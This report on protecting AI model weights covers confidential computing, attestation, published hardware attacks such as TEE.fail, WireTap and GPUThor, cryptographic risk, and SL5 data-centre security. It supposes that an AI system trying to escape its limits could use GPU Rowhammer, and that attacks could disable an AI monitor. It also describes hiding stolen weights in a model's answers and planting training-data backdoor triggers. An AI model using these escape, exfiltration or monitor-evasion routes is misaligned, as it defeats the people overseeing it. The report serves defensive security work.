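Protection also varies by manufacturer. Google's TPUs did not yet support protection on the accelerator itself, according to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The article also says that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. A thief who wants Anthropic's weights can therefore target whichever chips are least protected.

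### Phones, banks of servers and other people's buildings

The most ambitious public use protects users' data rather than a developer's weights. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, but in June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run on Google's cloud (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). The new servers combine Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with Intel processors running TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud (2026) describes the platform as a joint project with Apple, Intel and Nvidia.

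Here the user's phone checks each server and sends data only to those running software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple publishes that software so that outside researchers can look for flaws in the programs whose hashes the phones accept.

Apple supplements confidential computing with other safeguards. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one manufacturer's stolen key would not be enough to fake the attestation. To guard against supply-chain tampering, it also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. The ledger only accepts additions, and cryptographic checks can verify that no entry has been altered or deleted. Attested keys are kept in a separate virtual machine, isolated from outside input. These precautions suggest that Apple's engineers do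 not trust any single chipmaker's protection to be sufficient. The announcement describes an intended design, since Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during the summer of 2026.

AI developers have begun to use the same technology to put their models on customers' premises. Nvidia reports that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, and the server maker Dell use it on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights there. The customer keeps its data in-house, and SpaceXAI does not have to hand over a readable copy of its model.

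On October 21, 2026, Nvidia introduced a version of its confidential computing service for frontier developers, called Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. The developer rents an entire server and operates and verifies the software itself. The cloud company supplies the building and the electricity, but the security doesn't depend on trusting it. This suits companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though they must still trust Nvidia.

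### What a valid report leaves open

A matching hash shows that a program is the one the verifier approved, but it doesn't show that the verifier was right to approve it. If the program has a security flaw, every machine running it will still return a valid report. Nvidia therefore lists application vulnerabilities among the things its system does not cover.

The report also covers only what the machine measured. Software usually loads a model's weights after the initial measurements, so the report covers the weights only if the approved program hashes them too. The same is true of the instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. A developer that wants to prove which model is answering, and under which instructions, has to write the program to hash both.

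A valid report also doesn't show whether the chip's users are acting lawfully. It contains nothing about who is sending questions to the model or what they do with the answers. It doesn't show where the machine is, so a smuggled GPU can return the same report as one in a licensed data centre. Nvidia tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself" and advises them to consult their own compliance teams.

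Confidentiality can make oversight harder. A cloud company that cannot read a tenant's memory cannot check it for signs that the tenant is misusing a model. Nvidia also disables detailed GPU profiling in protected mode, because the measurements could leak secrets. The cloud company still has its billing records and can see how much data the tenant's chips send. To learn more, it would need the tenant to run a reporting program inside the protected area. Attestation could then confirm that the tenant was running it.

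The operator can still stop the machine. Nvidia and Gu et al. both treat this as a gap in the protection, since a hostile cloud company could shut down a customer's service at will. But the gap is useful for human control of AI, because people in the building can switch off a model even when its memory is encrypted.

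## How well does chip security withstand attack?

Confidential computing depends on secrets stored inside a processor. Anyone who extracts the key that signs a machine's attestation reports can use it to vouch for a different, unprotected machine. Researchers have extracted such keys repeatedly, and the equipment needed has become cheap.

Intel's SGX, which dates from 2015, has the longest record of failure. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted SGX attestation keys using software alone. In 2019 Plundervolt let an administrator corrupt calculations inside the protected area. In 2020 SGAxe extracted attestation keys again, from machines that had Intel's latest fixes. Intel had promised protection against software attacks, so it released updates each time.

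Several attacks published since mid-2025 are harder to fix. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap in September 2025 and TEE.fail four weeks later; *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the second. Researchers at the University of Toronto attacked the memory of graphics cards in *GPUHammer* (2025) and, far more effectively, in a successor, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the deepest secret in a generation of AMD server processors.

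| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Products | What the attacker gained | Maker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the server | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older (DDR4) memory | Contents of protected memory; on Intel, attestation keys too | Intel: outside the product's scope |
| WireTap | Physical access, for under 45 minutes | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A key for forging SGX reports | Intel: outside the product's scope |
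| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with current (DDR5) memory | Intel attestation keys; private keys from an AMD protected virtual machine | Intel: outside the product's scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| GPUHammer | Permission to run programs on the GPU | None | Nvidia A6000 with error correction off | The ability to ruin an AI model's accuracy | Nvidia: turn on error correction |
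| GPUThor | Permission to run programs on the GPU | None | Nvidia A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | On the A6000, control of the host computer, even with error correction on | Nvidia: updated guidance |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Administrator control of the server and its firmware | None | AMD EPYC 7003 ("Milan") | The root secret behind the chip's attestation keys | AMD: no action needed |

### What a stolen attestation key is worth

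A forged attestation report would lead an AI developer's key broker to release the model's decryption key to an unprotected machine, whose owner could then copy the weights. Chuang and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when they ran AI software with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check. They forged the Intel half of the evidence and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to break an Nvidia chip. A system that combines two chips' reports may therefore be only as trustworthy as the weaker chip.

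Earlier research estimated that the equipment for this type of attack cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also compromise the operating system, but someone who owns the server already controls that.

Breaking one machine can also expose many others. The Secret Network, a blockchain service with a market value of $57 million, shared one master key among all its validating servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted one server's private key, which was enough to obtain the master key and with it the whole network's confidential data. AI developers have a similar problem. Every cluster that serves a model holds the same weights, so a thief needs to break into only the least secure one.

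*TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that stopping these attacks requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot make those changes with an update on current chips. Intel's early SGX processors for PCs resisted these attacks, but they encrypted at most 512 megabytes of memory. To protect as much as a terabyte on servers, Intel moved to simpler encryption and gave up some of the older protections. Intel offers an extra memory-protection mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which helps against Battering RAM (Intel, 2025). But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the same two generations as affected by the TEE.fail attack.

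### Attacks without a visit to the building

GPUHammer and GPUThor are Rowhammer attacks, in which a program corrupts memory it has no permission to change. The attacker could be another customer sharing the same GPU. SecurityWeek reported that in the first Toronto tests, changing a single bit could cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Someone could use such an attack to disable an AI monitor without changing the monitoring software.

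Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which repairs single wrong bits, and this stopped the early attacks. A later one, *GPUBreach* (2026), went beyond damaging models and took control of the whole computer, but only with error correction off. GPUThor works even with error correction on. Lin and colleagues used it to produce between 500 and 23,500 times as many errors as earlier GPU attacks, too many for the correction to handle. On an A6000 with error correction on, they could crash the GPU about once an hour, and after about four days of preparation they could take over the host computer in under two minutes. They told Nvidia in April 2026, and Nvidia issued new guidance in August, according to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026).

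These four cards are workstation models. Lin and colleagues found no errors on the GPUs they tested that use high-bandwidth memory, the type in the H100 and other leading AI chips, so nobody has yet shown that this attack works on the hardware that runs frontier models. However, *GPUBreach* notes that Nvidia's security notice suggests several generations of its GPUs may be vulnerable to Rowhammer. The attack requires only permission to run programs on a GPU, which developers routinely give to AI agents, so an AI system trying to escape its limits could attempt it without human help.

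Shen and Qin's attack also works remotely, but it requires administrator control of the server. AMD's SEV-SNP signs attestation reports with a different key for each firmware version, so a machine running old, flawed firmware cannot pass as up to date. These keys all come from one root secret, which Shen and Qin extracted. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including the newest.

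AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* adds that a 2021 firmware release closed the flaw. This answer is weak if the chip's owner is the adversary, because the program that starts the chip is fixed in the silicon and does not stop the owner from reinstalling vulnerable firmware and taking the secret. The version-specific keys were supposed to let outsiders detect this, but they no longer can. A cautious verifier would have reason to reject all attestation from Milan processors.

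### Why the owner is the hardest adversary

The owner of a server can work on it for months in private, bring in specialists and try again after each failure, whereas a burglar in a data centre has a few minutes and has to avoid the guards. An owner with a thousand chips can sacrifice dozens for practice. The owner also controls the power supply, the cooling, the network and the operating system, all of which a chip's designers might otherwise use to detect an attack.

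Chipmakers know this and mostly do not promise to keep owners out. They designed server TEEs for cloud data centres, where the operator provides the locks and guards, and customers mainly worry about hackers or dishonest administrators working remotely. Protection against physical attack would also reduce memory capacity and speed and raise costs, which most customers do not want. AMD therefore states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel decided not to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM.

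When a company calls an attack "out of scope", it has not promised to protect against it, but it may still help. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different physical attack on its security processor, while noting in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack fell outside its threat model. AMD does promise to protect against administrators who attack through software, so the flaw of that kind described in its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* has a CVE number and a severity score.

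Intel advises anyone relying on a machine's attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. Its owner can help by showing which processors' certificates it holds. This advice is reasonable for an AI developer renting from a large cloud company, but it does not help with export rules or a treaty between rival states, where the chip's holder is the adversary. Physical attack is the main threat in these cases, so a threat model for them has to include it.

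Some blockchain networks have already relied on attestation without trusting the hardware's owner, letting anyone join with a server that passed, wherever it was. The WireTap researchers joined one such network's test version with a forged attestation report and received a secret that it shared only with approved members. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they recommended that the networks stop admitting arbitrary machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several networks are now adding checks that a processor sits in a secure cloud facility, or restricting access to a list of known processors, which in effect means trusting whoever runs the facility again.

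### Sealed cases and disappearing keys

Banks already use hardware that its owner cannot easily open. A hardware security module, which holds the cryptographic keys used for payment-card transactions, may have a fine mesh of wires around its circuits. Cutting or drilling through the mesh breaks a connection. Other sensors detect abnormal temperatures and voltages. If any of these sensors, including the mesh, detects an attack, the module erases its keys before the attacker can reach them. A battery keeps the sensors running while the module is unplugged.

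An AI chip is much harder to seal. An H100 can draw 700 watts, all of which has to leave the case as heat. The chip also needs fast connections to its neighbours, and every cable or cooling pipe gives an attacker a possible way in. Technicians also need access to replace failed parts. If rough handling during delivery set off the tamper sensors, a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars would become useless, so manufacturers would be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures among the research that AI treaties would need.

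Some keys cannot be erased. Nvidia burns one into each H100, where it remains even when the power is off. One alternative is a physically unclonable function, or PUF, a circuit that derives a key from tiny accidental differences between chips. For example, some memory cells tend to start as 0 and others as 1 when the power comes on, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. (Similar differences may help to identify a GPU remotely.) With a PUF, the key exists only while the chip is running, so someone who cuts open an unpowered chip finds no stored copy, and the cutting may disturb the pattern. But a PUF does not protect a key in use, so it would not have stopped TEE.fail, which obtained keys while the processor was using them.

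Chip security methods make tampering slower and more expensive, but none is known to stop a state with a good laboratory and many spare chips. The remaining defence is for inspectors to visit and look for signs of tampering.

### Is it enough to detect tampering?

Tamper-proof hardware would prevent interference, while tamper-evident hardware only reveals it afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues wanted hardware that resists physical tampering even by states. Ansari, who considers companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states as adversaries, argues for a lower standard, in which hardware for AI governance provides tamper-evident assurance like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Anyone with cutters can break an ordinary seal on a nuclear container, but the seal is useful because the inspectors will return and see that it is broken.

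Simple arithmetic supports this for violations that involve many chips. If a share *f* of a country's chips has been altered and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the probability that they find at least one altered chip is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and secretly removes the limits from 20,000, about the number needed to train a model like GPT-4 in a month. Inspectors who examined 20 chips would have a 99% chance of finding an altered one, if they always recognised the signs of tampering. Few governments would take that risk if being caught had serious consequences.

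Inspections are much less likely to catch the country if it needs to tamper with only one chip. If it opens a single chip to steal the attestation key, inspectors who examine 10,000 of the 100,000 chips have only a 10% chance of finding that chip. The country might then use the stolen key to authenticate thousands of machines elsewhere. The verifier can limit a stolen key's use to one machine by keeping a register of chips, giving each chip its own key, and treating a key used by two machines as evidence of cheating.

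Detection also comes too late to protect a secret. A broken seal might show that someone opened a server last month, but the developer cannot recover weights that were copied at the time. Detection also requires inspectors to reach the chip, so evidence of tampering won't deter a smuggler who has moved a GPU to an undeclared warehouse. Ansari's standard is therefore sensible for a treaty that governs large-scale use and whose members admit inspectors, but much less useful to a government trying to control chips that have already disappeared.

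Baker and colleagues warn that relying on security features inside AI chips poses "severe security challenges", including suppliers that one side does not trust. A tamper-evident seal shows only whether a chip has changed since it was sealed, so it would not reveal a back door built in at the factory. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the chip matched an agreed design, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scan of a chip with its design files among the unsolved research problems. They also want openly published designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, which the leading chipmakers would then have to adopt. Existing chips that turn out to be insecure might need replacing.

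After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they could outline a plausible solution to every difficulty they had identified. But until researchers make substantial progress, they expect that states could get round the hardware checks, and they would combine those checks with separate devices and information from people who work in the data centres. Ansari, too, finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari's argument lowers the standard the hardware has to meet, but no AI chip has yet been shown to meet even this lower standard against a state.

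### Cryptography that ages inside the chip

Seals and sensors protect a key from someone who handles the chip, but they don't help if a mathematician or an AI system finds a way to calculate the key from public information. AMD's attestation keys use ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. An attacker who could work out an ECDSA private key from its public key could forge a chip's attestation reports on a laptop, without opening the chip.

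If the signature method a chip uses for its reports is broken, new firmware can replace it with a better one. But the boot program that checks the firmware is built into the silicon and cannot be updated, and its public key is often fixed there too. If the boot program's signature method is broken, the chip will accept forged firmware, and its later checks will be worthless.

Some proposed controls could not be repaired if their cryptography were broken. Ansari notes that the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would place circuits for ECDSA, a digital signature algorithm, in thousands of small blocks on each chip, with the public keys in permanent memory. This keeps the owner from substituting a different key, but if ECDSA failed, nobody could fix the switches and an owner could forge permission to keep the chip running.

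Even where an update is possible, it has to arrive before the old signature algorithm is broken. A chip can generate a new key for a stronger algorithm, but its manufacturer has to certify that the key belongs to a genuine chip. While the old algorithm is still secure, the chip can prove this remotely with a signature from its old key. Once the algorithm is broken, an impostor could forge that signature, so someone would have to examine the chip in person or replace it.

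This problem became more pressing in the first days of December 2026, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed new findings that affect the security of some cryptography already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

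Nobody outside the agencies and companies concerned can therefore say whether attestation is at risk. If the discovery affects a signature method that AI chips use, attackers could become able to forge reports and firmware without physical access, and chips with that method in their permanent boot program would be the hardest to fix. If it weakens only the methods for agreeing on a secret key, the reports would still be sound, but someone who had recorded encrypted traffic between a developer and a data centre might be able to read it, including any decryption key for the model's weights. If it concerns only algorithms that AI chips do not use, attestation would be no weaker than before.

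A manufacturer has to plan its next chip before the answer is known. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. The usual remedy, named in the title, is to design systems so that their algorithms can be replaced. Simply building in the new quantum-resistant methods could lead to the same problem, since Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on that next generation of cryptography the same week. But if a chip's root of trust can be replaced, an attacker may be able to replace it too. Shen and Qin recommend that AMD remove support for custom root keys from its processors, because an attacker can use that feature to make the chip accept malicious firmware.

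## How is an AI data centre secured against theft and sabotage?

When a developer guards its own model, much of the protection comes from physical barriers, network security and staff rules rather than from the chips. The protection needed depends on who might try to steal the model. In 2024 RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a Security Level for each. It drew on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods.

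| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
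| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The same country can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. A leading state can run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but it gives only a handful top priority.

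RAND warned that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

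### A building designed for SL5

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard describes what a developer would have to build. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it in June. It has 43 controls in 10 families, written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. SL5 would need many other controls too, but they started with these because buildings, chips and vetted staff take years to prepare. Their goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

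The design has an outer network and an inner one. The outer network has no connection to the internet, but it can join several buildings through encrypted links. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and every machine that reads them directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only digitally signed code that has passed testing. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that AI models design and run take place on confined machines outside the enclaves.

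The rooms follow the US government's rules for places that handle its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and wireless devices are forbidden. Electronics give off radio signals that can reveal the data inside them, so racks holding weights need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

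Thiergart and colleagues also list what the accelerators must do to protect the weights even if an attacker has taken over the host computer.

- **Built-in root of trust.** Each chip keeps its secret key in storage that the host cannot read. Accelerators use these keys to identify one another directly, without relying on the host, and to support attestation.
- **Memory closed to the host.** The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host may read, and even the host's administrator cannot overrule it. Nvidia's Blackwell falls short here because its memory isolation depends on a TEE in the main processor.
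- **Encrypted links.** The chips encrypt everything they send one another, so a tapped cable reveals nothing useful.
- **Tamper protection.** This has to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the key store, because the weights are unencrypted there during use. A chip that detects tampering might erase its secrets.
- **Checks on code.** The chip refuses any firmware or program without a valid signature, including the small routines that make up a larger job.

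Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to stop attackers from combining approved routines to extract data. Firmware could require routines to run in an approved order, or developers could merge them into larger programs and check that each program leaks nothing. They list whether either approach is feasible as an open question.

Current commercial accelerators lack some of the listed features, and a buyer cannot add them later. The developer has to persuade the chipmaker to include them before the design is final, and then test a sample of the finished chips before accepting delivery.

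### Too big to steal quickly

Most secrets worth stealing, such as passwords, are small, but model weights fill terabytes. A thief who has taken over the servers still has to move all that data out of the building, so Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the total amount that can leave.

The time needed to remove a model is:

T = M / (c × R)

Here M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the factor by which the thief can compress them, and R is the rate at which data can leave, in bits per second. A model with a trillion weights stored in 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6×10¹³ bits. Sending the uncompressed file out would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit per second, a speed many homes can get. At 1 megabit per second it would take about 185 days.

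| Outbound limit | No compression | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days | 1.9 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 3.2 years | 185 days |

Thiergart and colleagues make such a cap the last line of defence for each enclave. They want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. The cap limits the speed of all traffic, so unlike a filter that looks for suspicious traffic, it doesn't depend on detecting the thief.

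A slow link also limits how many users a model can serve. At about six bytes per English word, a link of 1 megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words a second, enough for 400 simultaneous answers at 50 words a second each. This might suit a laboratory whose model mostly serves its own researchers, but not a popular public service. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Sending that much text takes about 56 megabits per second, and at that rate 2 terabytes could leave in a little over three days. A thief who used the whole link would be noticed because paying customers would lose service. A thief who used 2% of it would need about five and a half months, or less than two days if the data were compressed 100-fold.

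The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others expected them to be ineffective and very disruptive. They may have been picturing different uses, since the numbers work out much better for internal research than for a mass-market service.

Developers can save bandwidth by doing more processing inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer, or sending out only a summary of results. A safety monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave too.

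Training across several sites is harder to accommodate. Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model almost in real time, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across sites infeasible. One idea, which they call speculative, is for the sites to train separately and exchange drives once a day.

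Compression weakens the defence considerably. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief can shrink a model much further than a company serving customers would, because the thief can spend time and computing power restoring it afterwards. They made a model of 1.5 billion weights about 16 times smaller, and after some further training it had lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. They estimate that compression of 16 to 100 times could cut the time needed for a theft from months to days. They suggest that 160 times may be possible for a model of 70 billion weights, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on tests of a restored model.

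A shorter theft is also less likely to be caught. If the defenders have a 1% chance of noticing on any given day, a theft lasting 185 days succeeds about 16% of the time, and one lasting 12 days succeeds about 89% of the time. A developer who sets the cap by the size of the file on disk will therefore greatly overestimate the protection it gives. Lowering the cap a hundredfold restores the original 185 days against the strongest compression in the table, but leaves room for only about four answers at a time. Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make weights harder to compress or to find. They favour hidden watermarks, which take few resources but only help to trace a model after someone has stolen it.

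A patient thief might hide the model's weights in its ordinary answers. A compromised server can encode information in its choice between equally plausible words, and nobody can block that channel without shutting down the service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defence in which a second, trusted server reruns the same prompt with the same random numbers and checks that it gets the same words. This check can detect hidden data, but it prevents a leak only if the developer holds each answer back until it passes.

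Even honest servers don't always match, because tiny rounding differences can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of ordinary answers, depending on the model. They therefore built a test that gathers evidence over many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It caught every simulated attack by a thief who did not know the server's random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

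A thief who did know them could hide much better. On one of the four models, the test failed to detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At that rate, stealing 2 terabytes of uncompressed data would take about 11 years of OpenAI's entire output as of early 2024, and the thief would have to receive all of it. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 6,300 words. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that leaking data this slowly makes it hard to steal a whole model but not small secrets. If the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights and the small secret is its key, the cap will not protect the weights.

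### Parts that arrive already compromised

An attacker who can't get into the building may be able to tamper with equipment on its way there. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 experts, warns that attackers could alter cables or parts of the cooling and power systems. It describes components made in China as especially risky, and AI data centres currently depend on some of them. Implants can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

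Thiergart and colleagues propose X-ray and electrical inspection of critical parts. They also propose placing two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on every link between buildings, so that a back door in one is not enough to read the traffic. But ten of their 43 controls mostly consist of following NIST's existing supply-chain guidance. This part of the draft is less detailed than the network design, perhaps because a developer has much less control over other companies' factories. An alteration made during chip production could bypass every other protection on the accelerator, and few buyers can easily switch suppliers. The small number of vendors leaves buyers with little leverage, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026).

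The management computer inside each server (the baseboard management controller, or BMC) is another weak point. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it runs independently of the operating system, and that altered firmware can remain after the operating system or disk is replaced. Researchers have found several serious flaws in BMCs, including some that give an outsider full remote access.

BMCs usually connect to a management network, separate from the main network that carries the model's work. A cap on data leaving through the main network therefore does not limit data leaving through the management network, which IAPS lists as a possible route for stolen weights. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management network and giving it the highest level of protection, because an intruder there could spread across the whole cluster.

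### Vetting the people inside

Governments protect secrets partly by investigating the people who handle them, using records that companies cannot see. Thiergart and colleagues propose a substitute that companies could run themselves, with five sensitivity levels. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US security clearance form, and for the top two levels investigators would also interview the candidate and people who know them. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the higher levels would have to report foreign contacts, and those at the top would accept restrictions on their next job.

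Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and they must enter in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest a private company could feasibly run, but doubt it is strong enough against the states they have in mind. They suggest that developers may need government help through classified contracts or new laws. They leave open how to vet foreign nationals to the same standard and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they want.

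The simplest way to reduce the danger is to trust fewer people. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer kept the number of people with access in the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the model through software that doesn't allow them to copy it.

### Sabotage

Limits on what can leave the data centre don't prevent sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. An attacker who wants to slow down a rival could cut the power or cooling, or damage the model during training.

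Careful sabotage of a training run could look like ordinary hardware failure, and engineers might spend weeks looking for a bad chip instead of an intruder. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run that has lasted weeks. Some defective chips also pass the manufacturer's tests and then produce wrong answers without any error message. Google screens its hardware and adds software checks and redundancy to catch these silent errors, and the same measures should catch some deliberate ones.

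Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can recover from failures. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that these copies are portable. A thief can steal one, and a saboteur can alter one so that the next restart continues from a corrupted model. The foundation finds that existing security standards don't adequately cover either danger.

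Training data can carry an attack as well. Someone could plant text on public websites that trains a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. An air gap doesn't stop this, because the developer brings the data in on purpose. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until automatic screening clears it, with people reviewing whatever the software flags. They admit that even the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker.

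### What data centres and laboratories have achieved

No established security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used general standards with the needs of a frontier training cluster. It found them sound for the environments they were written for. But they mostly assume that the important traffic crosses the data centre's boundary, where tools such as firewalls can inspect it. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators, at speeds that ordinary inspection tools may not handle.

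NIST's draft by Guo and Tomlinson followed in July 2026. Its advice includes logging what users ask and what models answer, requiring a person to approve critical actions, and checking every request as if an intruder had sent it. It also mentions limiting the data that passes into and out of some high-security sites. It leaves the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate project, and these are among the things that take longest to prepare.

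The public could comment on the draft until September 25, 2026. Companies don't have to follow it, although *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that similar earlier NIST guidance became compulsory for some government contractors. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body ETSI has published its own requirements for AI computing platforms. These include secure boot, separation between customers who share an accelerator, and a ban on remote access to the most powerful accounts.

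Less is known about the leading laboratories. Several have published frameworks that promise stronger security for more capable models, but RAND found in 2024 that these did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that the security Anthropic set out in 2025 for its third AI safety level, ASL-3, did include limits on outbound bandwidth. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is not equivalent to SL3.

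In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, the SL5 Task Force's lead said that nobody had publicly stated which of RAND's security levels the laboratories meet. According to the same talk, some researchers still had weights on their own hardware, including laptops, though this was likely to become rarer. A laboratory that allows this fails one of RAND's requirements for SL2. The SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but these don't commit either company to building what the draft describes.

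### Research speed and the case for starting now

SL5 would slow research. Researchers often try something, look at the result and try again a minute later, but in a Weight Enclave each new piece of code would have to be tested and signed first. This would also affect safety researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they need direct access to the weights. If only one company accepted these delays, it could fall behind its competitors. IAPS adds that companies are likely to spend too little on preventing breaches, because some of the harm falls on national security and on other firms.

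Thiergart and colleagues try to avoid much of this burden by asking developers to prepare for SL5 without yet operating at it. A shielded room doesn't slow anyone down while the ordinary rules still apply inside it, and neither does an unused security feature on a chip. The argument for starting now is strongest for measures like these, which a developer can't add quickly. IAPS likewise argues that security in data centres generally is simpler and cheaper to build in than to add later, and that companies are building them at an unprecedented rate. The argument for starting now is weaker for daily restrictions such as the ban on interactive coding, which a company could introduce in months.

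Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be able to build its own successor within one or two years. On either forecast, the models that most need protection could arrive before the buildings and chips are ready, even if everything goes to plan.

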